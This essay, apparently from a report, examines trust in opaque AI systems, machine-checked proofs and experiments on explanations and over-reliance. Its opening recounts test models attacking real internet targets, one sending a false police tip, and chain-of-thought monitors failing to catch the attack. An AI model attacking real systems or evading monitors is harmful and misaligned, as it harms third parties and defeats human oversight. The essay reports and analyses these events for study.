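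Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation, so Anthropic at first said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said it believed.

Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the record with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, became much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

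These experiments showed which facts would have changed each model's behaviour. The CJEU had this kind of counterfactual in mind, though for a phone contract rather than an attack. Anthropic also searched its training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and didn't find a single root cause.

Anthropic didn't need an explanation to say how people could have prevented the incidents. It believes none would have occurred if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also agreed to let METR, the independent evaluator, examine the records and interview staff, much as an auditor would under the Illinois law.

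### Seventy-two days in a log

Anthropic had a record of the Philadelphia tip from the moment the model sent it, but took 72 days to find it and another nine to tell the police. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They could not have corrected their records or complained any earlier, because they didn't know a machine had written to them. None of this was due to the opacity of neural networks, since a person who read the log that night would have understood the problem immediately.

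Nobody read the record, and companies now produce far more of these records than people could read. When Anthropic widened its search for cybersecurity incidents, it had to cover about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. An earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed an incident from January because it left out some of the tests with internet access.

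Using AI to read the logs brings back some of the opacity. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's chain of thought and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that it was in a simulation. Other monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught such behaviour reliably. By the time it published the October report, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

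The new state laws might not have shortened the delay. California's 15 days begin when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that is slow to read its logs doesn't miss the deadline. The false tip probably wouldn't have counted anyway, because SB 53 limits the term "critical safety incident" to much more serious events, such as injury or death caused by losing control of a model.

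## When is it reasonable to trust an output that no one can explain?

A bank that can't explain why its model refused an applicant can still say how often the model is wrong. Some philosophers think a good enough track record justifies believing a model's outputs, even if no one understands them. Others would accept an opaque model's output only if someone can check it in another way.

The best-known version of the first view is computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018 for computer simulations. In a later statement quoted by Doboszewski and Elder, Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that researchers may believe an AI system's results if a reliable process "yields, most of the time, trustworthy results". Durán and Formanek counted past successes as evidence of reliability, along with tests of the code, agreement with other models of the same thing, and the judgement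 of experts in the subject.

David Watson, a critic of opaque models, asks how we can be sure a model is right when we have no idea why it predicts what it does. Doboszewski and Elder reply that people already trust scientific instruments, such as microscopes, without understanding how they work. Refusing to use opaque models can also mean needing more data. According to a review of Higgs boson measurements, cited by Physics World, physicists would have needed 15% to 125% more data to get equally sensitive results without machine learning.

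### What a track record covers

Suppose a model has diagnosed 1,000 patients without a mistake. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a record is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

A model with a true error rate of 3 in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of making no errors in a test of 1,000 patients. If a model makes none, its true error rate is therefore probably below 3 in 1,000. But this calculation assumes that the tested patients and future patients are random samples from the same population. Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on one group. If 20 of the 1,000 patients had asthma and the model was wrong about all of them but right about everyone else, it would still be 98% accurate.

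Shortcuts, such as the grass that Pomerleau's driving network steered by, make this worse. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) describes networks that classify medical images as cancerous by using non-medical information in the image. Ratti points out that such errors are hard to anticipate because the patterns a network uses often don't match any concept people have. Two models that give the same outputs on every test can still differ on the next case, like the two "exclusive or" networks.

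A reliabilist can answer that this is a reason to test models at several hospitals. That would help, but someone still has to decide which differences between hospitals matter. A new brand of scanner might not affect one network but make another much less accurate. To judge which cases are similar enough to the tested ones, people need to know something about what the network responds to, which is hard to find out when the network is opaque. They may not need a full explanation, though, since knowing that a network responded to grass was enough to predict that it would have trouble on bridges.

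### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London argued that medicine already accepts treatments that no one can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They use both drugs because patients who take them do better. London thought doctors should judge AI systems the same way, and that demanding explanations at the expense of accuracy could harm patients.

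A plausible explanation can be dangerous. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats can kill. Everyone could follow the reasoning, but it took a trial to show that the conclusion was wrong. When researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

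However, that trial measured whether patients survived, while developers often test a diagnostic model only on old records. The pneumonia networks did well on such a test despite their dangerous advice about asthma. A trial comparing patients treated on the networks' advice with other patients might have revealed the danger, but some of the patients treated on that advice would have been harmed.

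A drug is also the same chemical in every pill, whereas a company may retrain its model every few months, and a trial of the old version may provide little evidence about the new one. London's comparison therefore supports relying on a model only if it has passed a trial like a drug's, not just been tested on past cases, and only while the model and the patients it is used on stay much the same.

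### A hint that someone then checks

Duede avoids much of this problem by asking what scientists do with an output. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. If a chemist gets an idea from a dream and an experiment confirms the idea, nobody has to explain the dream. Duede argues that a network's opacity is just as harmless when the network only suggests what to investigate.

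His main example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe a knot with geometric quantities, such as its volume, and with algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature. They suspected that the two kinds were connected but didn't know how. They proceeded in several steps:

1. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so there was probably a connection to find.
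2. They calculated how strongly each geometric quantity affected the network's error. Three of them mattered most.
3. They combined those three into a new quantity, the "natural slope", and guessed a formula relating it to the signature.
4. They looked for exceptions to the formula, found some, and proved a corrected version.

The formula they first guessed was wrong even though it had fitted large collections of knots, so a track record alone would have misled them. The final proof doesn't rely on the network and would still hold if the network had been wrong about every knot. The second step used a kind of attribution score, which can be a poor guide to what a model does. In this project, a misleading score would have wasted some of the mathematicians' time but could not have affected whether the theorem was true.

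Duede's argument applies only when another check exists and someone carries it out. Doboszewski and Elder reach a similar conclusion about pictures of black holes, which astronomers reconstruct from sparse radio data that fit many different images. They would trust an opaque network to reconstruct these pictures only where other methods provide independent checks, and in those cases they see little need to make the network interpretable.

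The check has to be independent. To study the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, astronomers rely on simulations of hot plasma that they don't fully understand. A network trained on those simulations and tested on more of them could pass while repeating all of the simulations' errors.

### Checking the output instead of the network

How much anyone has to rely on a model's record therefore depends on what it produces.

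| Output | How someone can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Run a proof checker | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Protein structure | Measure the protein in a laboratory | Errors about proteins nobody has measured |
| Forecast | Wait, then score it | A later change in conditions |
| Advice on a single case | Often impossible in time | What would have happened otherwise |

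Proofs are the clearest case. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) starts with the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. In the 1970s, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them all, which took more than a month. Nobody could check the result by hand, but Appel and Haken understood every kind of step the program took.

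Duede and Davey then imagine giving the 1,834 cases to a neural network that has never made a mistake on such problems. They compare this to asking a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A long record of right answers would be evidence that the next answer is right, but it would not amount to mathematical knowledge. If the network instead writes out a proof, and a proof checker that people understand accepts it, Duede and Davey think people know the theorem, regardless of where the proof came from or whether anyone can read it.

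### A proof from an Anthropic model

In December 2026 Anthropic published a proof of this kind, which settled the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace of the rotation. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, has a closed invariant subspace besides the origin and the whole space. A bounded linear operator is, roughly, a rule that moves points while keeping lines straight and limiting how much distances can stretch. A closed subspace contains all its limit points.

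People had got the invariant subspace problem wrong before. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recalls that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced in January 2013 that the answer was yes. Within days someone found a gap in their argument, and they withdrew it. Enflo's *On the invariant subspace problem in Hilbert spaces* (2023) also argues that the answer is yes.

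On 14 November, an internal version of Claude found that the answer is no. It constructed an operator with no such subspace by taking the limit of a series of operators built from larger and larger finite blocks. The paper is only five pages long, and Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument. Anthropic also published a version in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

Nobody had to know how Claude found the operator to check that it works, but they did have to check a few other things:

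- **Is the proof complete?** Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the Lean version from its source files and found no missing steps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard ones.
- **Does the checker work?** Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw that let Lean accept a bogus proof a few lines long. It affected stable versions up to 4.33.1. Anthropic's proof used version 4.34.1, which includes the correction, and Go Check Yourself also ran the proof through three checkers written in different programming languages.
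- **Does it prove the right theorem?** Matemáticas y sus fronteras warns that no machine checks whether the statement in Lean matches the one in the paper. The two versions also differ in some details, such as the sense in which the operator is a limit.

The last question matters because mathematicians had already found such operators in the 1980s, in a broader class of spaces called Banach spaces. A correct proof about the wrong spaces could therefore have shown nothing new. Go Check Yourself expanded every definition in the Lean statement and confirmed that it was about Hilbert space. It also deleted the word "closed", which makes the theorem false, and the checker rejected the altered version.

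A person still has to read the theorem's statement and decide whether it means what mathematicians intended, but this is far less work than reading a long proof. Anthropic's machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines. To confirm that the proof established the right result, Anthropic used a program to compare its final statement with the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

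Most mathematical arguments from language models don't come with a Lean version. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes asking two or three other models what is wrong with a promising argument, then reading it critically himself. He finds their objections useful but doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive, because their errors are not independent. Three models that were each wrong 10% of the time would all be wrong together in only 1 of 1,000 cases if their errors were unrelated, but this could rise to almost 100 if they had all learned the same mistakes.

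### Proteins, forecasts and patients

A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, which biologists can work out by experiment. Every two years they hold a competition to predict shapes that the entrants can't look up. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold won in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 did far better in 2020. Beisbart reports that AlphaFold 2 has since predicted more than 200 million structures, and that a high fraction of those compared with data are highly accurate. He thinks this record justifies believing its next prediction, at least as a very good approximation.

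Duede is less willing to rely on the record. He cites protein folding as a case where scientists treat the network's output as a finding, so the network's opacity keeps them from properly evaluating the reasons for it. The disagreement matters most for proteins unlike those in the comparisons. A biologist who uses a predicted shape to choose the next experiment will soon find out if it is wrong, but one who enters it in a database as established fact may mislead others for years. Experiments have covered only a small fraction of the 200 million.

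Forecasts get checked by events, but a single event rarely settles much. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain and the day is dry, the model may still be a good one. Forecasters therefore average a score over many days, such as

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. If it rains on 70% of the days with that forecast, the average is 0.21, which beats the 0.25 that anyone could get by always saying 50%.

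Weather forecasters can check their predictions against what happened because the weather doesn't depend on the forecast. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. If a judge imprisons a defendant because a program rated him a high risk, nobody can find out whether he would have committed another crime during that time. In both cases, the model's record covers only the people it rated favorably, and its worst mistakes may involve the people it rated unfavorably.

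Advice to one person is often harder still to check. If a patient follows a model's advice to have an operation and recovers, she can't see whether she would have recovered without it. Before deciding, she can check parts of the advice, such as whether a study it cites exists, and she can ask a doctor who hasn't seen the model's answer. For the rest, she has to rely on how well the model has advised similar patients, if anyone has measured that.

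How good that record needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. It's reasonable to follow a model's untested suggestion for a dinner recipe, because the worst likely result is a bad dinner. It isn't reasonable to stop taking heart medicine on the same evidence. (People don't always weigh advice this way.)

### Results that people can trust but not understand

A checked proof can make mathematicians certain that a result is true without helping them understand why. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that the goal of academic mathematics is understanding, not just answers. He also thinks that understanding and usefulness can't be separated, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. For example, an engineer might ask whether a method always works, get a correct "no", and never learn that it fails only in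 cases that don't concern her.

Tao (2026), in *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*, shows what it takes to go from having an answer to understanding it. The HRT conjecture states that if a function fades away at a distance, as a short burst of sound does, then copies of it shifted in time and pitch by different amounts can never cancel out exactly, however much the copies are amplified. Four mathematicians, with help from AI, found a function for which 12 copies do cancel out.

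Terence Tao, who had once briefly tried the problem, compared the counterexample to the conjecture with what people had already proved. Earlier work had shown that the copies can't cancel if all the shifts lie on a regular grid. In the new example, 11 of the 12 shifts lie on such a grid, so it breaks the earlier condition by as little as possible. Someone who knows this has a much better idea of where else to look for such examples. The original paper made this comparison easier because its final argument was written by hand and included a readable overview. For the invariant subspace problem, the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step account of Claude's construction within days.

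Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable because he thinks the whole goal of physics is to understand things from first principles. But he also thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

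Krenn's program MELVIN designed quantum physics experiments that other teams went on to perform, so physicists could test its designs even if they didn't understand them. Scientific American reports that he and his colleagues needed days or even weeks to understand some of the designs. Once they did, they could immediately generalise the solution to other problems, which a successful experiment alone would not have let them do. They then wrote a program called THESEUS, whose designs they could understand almost at once.

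Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tried to teach people what a network has learned instead of making the network's output easier to read. She and her colleagues used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. They looked for patterns in its activations that corresponded to concepts in its play. They kept the concepts that another network could learn from examples and that seemed rare in games between people.

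Four grandmasters then solved chess puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in such puzzles, and solved new ones. Nobody explained the concepts in words. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones, and their comments suggested that they had consciously understood some of the ideas behind the moves. Some of the improvement could be due to chance, since there were only four players, or to practice with this type of puzzle. According to Newsroom America, it is hard to judge how complete their understanding was.

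The method may not work as well in science, which has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A grandmaster can use an idea well without being able to put it into words, because the game will show whether the move was good. A physicist who learned to predict experimental results this way would still have to explain their method to colleagues, and would probably want to understand it too.

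## Do explanations help people judge when to rely on a model?

A doctor can learn from a model's track record how often it is right, but not whether today's diagnosis is one of its mistakes. Many researchers hoped that explanations would help people notice such mistakes. For example, a doctor who learned that a model had diagnosed flu because of the date would know to be careful. Even an unfaithful explanation might help if it contained an error the doctor could see.

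Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance. An explanation can make people accept more outputs without making them better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, as in this invented example with 50 right outputs and 50 wrong ones.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
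|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 30 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 30 |
| Good decisions (right accepted or wrong rejected) | 60 | 60 |

The explanations persuaded people to accept 20 more answers, but half of those were wrong, so their decisions were no better overall.

Now suppose that 80 of the 100 answers had been right, and that people accepted the same percentages of right and wrong answers as before. They would have made 60 good decisions without explanations and 72 with them, but they would have made 80 by accepting every answer without reading it. When a model is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often can improve their results. Experiments therefore need to separately measure how often people accept right and wrong answers.

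### Seeing inside a simple model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model multiplied facts about an apartment by fixed amounts, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and added up the results. Some people saw these amounts and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two facts or eight, but everyone saw the same predictions for the same apartments.

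In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see how the two-fact model worked were better at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow it any more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would usually have improved their estimates. The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was much too high. People who could see how the model worked corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. The researchers got the same result with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high.

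The likely reason is that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, some people saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the gap between the groups essentially disappeared. People who could see inside the model also corrected its mistakes better in the third experiment, where everyone estimated the prices before seeing the model.

### Explanations that persuade

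Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in every earlier experiment that seemed to favour explanations, the model alone would have done better than people working with it, as in the example with 80 right answers. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from an American law school admission test.

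Everyone who had the model's help saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, such as the words that LIME had scored as most important. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the model was right 84% of the time. People with the model's help were right 89% of the time without an explanation, and 88% of the time when they also saw the words supporting its answer. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the tasks.

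On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer tended to help people when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than those who didn't when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes were obvious, so people may have learned to rely on it less.

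Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight questions about little-known facts, each with two possible answers. A fictional AI called Theta got half of them wrong. The last column gives the average of people's accuracy when Theta was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

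| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without explanations, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

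Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People relied less on wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations than on wrong answers with no explanation.

In experiments described in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

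### Sources that few people open

Sources helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but people clicked a link in only 22% to 28% of the cases where they could. The links were also real and relevant, which isn't always true of a language model's references.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 83 of the 197 people who received citations checked at least one. People trusted answers less when they had checked the citations, although they may have chosen to check answers they already doubted. Some citations were random, and people who checked those trusted the answers no more than answers without citations.

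People may not notice bad references even when they pay attention. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment on search engines that use AI, found that people spent more time on their first answer if it came with references. It found no evidence that they noticed when some of those references were invalid.

### Telling people that a model is unsure

A model could also display a warning when it is likely to be wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this with 192 people, who answered eight difficult medical questions. A language model had answered half of the questions correctly. One group saw only the model's answers. The other groups also saw its uncertainty, shown as one figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the argument, or red highlighting on individual words.

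People who saw highlighted words agreed with the model more often than those who saw no uncertainty warnings (73.0% against 67.4%). Those who saw a figure for each step agreed about as often as the group with no warnings, but were less likely to open the model's links (32% against 56%) or search the web (25% against 34%). Perhaps the figures made them feel that someone had already done the checking. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%.

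Language models are often confident when they are wrong, and a display of the model's confidence can't warn people about an error that the model rates as unlikely. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which first-person wording ("I'm not sure, but...") reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* reports that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording of explanations matched the model's internal confidence.

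Explaining why a model is uncertain may add little. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment with about 200 people in which such explanations didn't change how confident participants were in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the system.

### Showing the model's reasoning

Reasoning models can show users their chain of thought, or a summary of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how this affects people who can't easily check an answer themselves. The study gave high-school graduates eight problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

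| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full chain of thought accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Arguments on both sides gave the most promising result, but each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven judgements.

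People also said that 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the chains of thought had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. But a different model had written the arguments afterwards, so they did not record how DeepSeek R1 reached its answers.

### Radiologists and other clinicians

Professionals might be better at spotting a bad explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

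Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped the radiologists notice GPT-4's errors.

The evidence that explanations help people judge when to rely on a model is weaker than it looks. Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when they saw its reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw only a diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% against 75%), so the radiologists who saw the reasoning had better advice. Among patients for whom GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference, although this comparison also left out cases where the AI's help mattered most. The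 list of five diagnoses seems to have been harmful when its first suggestion was wrong, because radiologists followed that suggestion 63% to 80% of the time.

Explanations also did harm in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, an experiment on choosing antidepressants. Clinicians chose correctly 35.7% of the time without a recommendation, but 26.2% of the time when they saw a wrong recommendation with an explanation listing the patient's relevant characteristics. Explanations made no significant difference when the recommendation was right.

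Experience reduces over-reliance but does not prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with unexplained suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

### Combining the experiments

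*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores vary), but worse by 0.23 than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

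One study suggests that skill at a task may matter more than explanations, because people who are good at the task may also be better at judging when to overrule the AI. The AI was 73% accurate on both of the study's tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

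In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger analysis of generative AI in which AI agents found and analysed 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and worse than the better of the two (by 0.35). This time, the gains over people working alone were larger in experiments with explanations, but those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways. If a model is more accurate than the people using it, explanations could also produce such gains just by persuading them to follow it, as in the example with 80 right answers.

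### When checking is cheap

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose a theory that fits many of these results. They argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only if it lets them verify the model's answer. Suppose a model answers that a lease forbids subletting and cites clause 14. The tenant can check this by reading clause 14 instead of the whole lease. But if a model rejects a job applicant and gives "years of experience" a score of 0.2, the employer can't use that score to check whether the decision was right. Fok and Weld think that most tasks are more like hiring, and that no kind of explanation would make them easy to check.

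For an explanation to help, people also have to think that checking the AI's answer is worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how much people over-relied on the AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions. Earlier experiments may have found no benefit partly because reading the explanation was about as much work as doing the task.

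Explanations can also help people accept good advice without making them accept more bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI that used several kinds of input. Explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance slightly, by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave a separate one for each kind of input. There was no measurable drop in how often people rejected wrong advice.

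### Outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments differ from everyday use in ways that could change the results. In several, half of the AI's answers were wrong, whereas someone who uses a good model every day may see few mistakes and stop looking for them. Participants usually had little to lose, knew little about the questions and couldn't ask the AI to clarify. Many experiments used models that were out of date by late 2026. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to notice.

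In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in a real clinic, researchers tested whether a program could tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The program did little better than chance, which suggests that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, though the chatbot could have influenced them in ways that didn't show in their notes.

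Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 exchanges from real chatbot conversations. When a chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation, users asked for support or disputed it in 28.7% of their replies. About 32% of these chatbot answers appealed to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The 32% is probably too high, because a small check found that about a third of the appeals the software detected were false positives. Some links may also be missing from the saved conversations.

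When an answer expressed uncertainty, users were only slightly more likely to question it overall, but in conversations about technical problems they were more likely to ask for support and less likely to dispute the answer. An experiment on medical questions may therefore be a poor guide to how people use a chatbot to fix a printer. The transcripts are also limited, because Biswas and Lin had to count users who moved on without comment as accepting the answer, even if they had checked it somewhere else.
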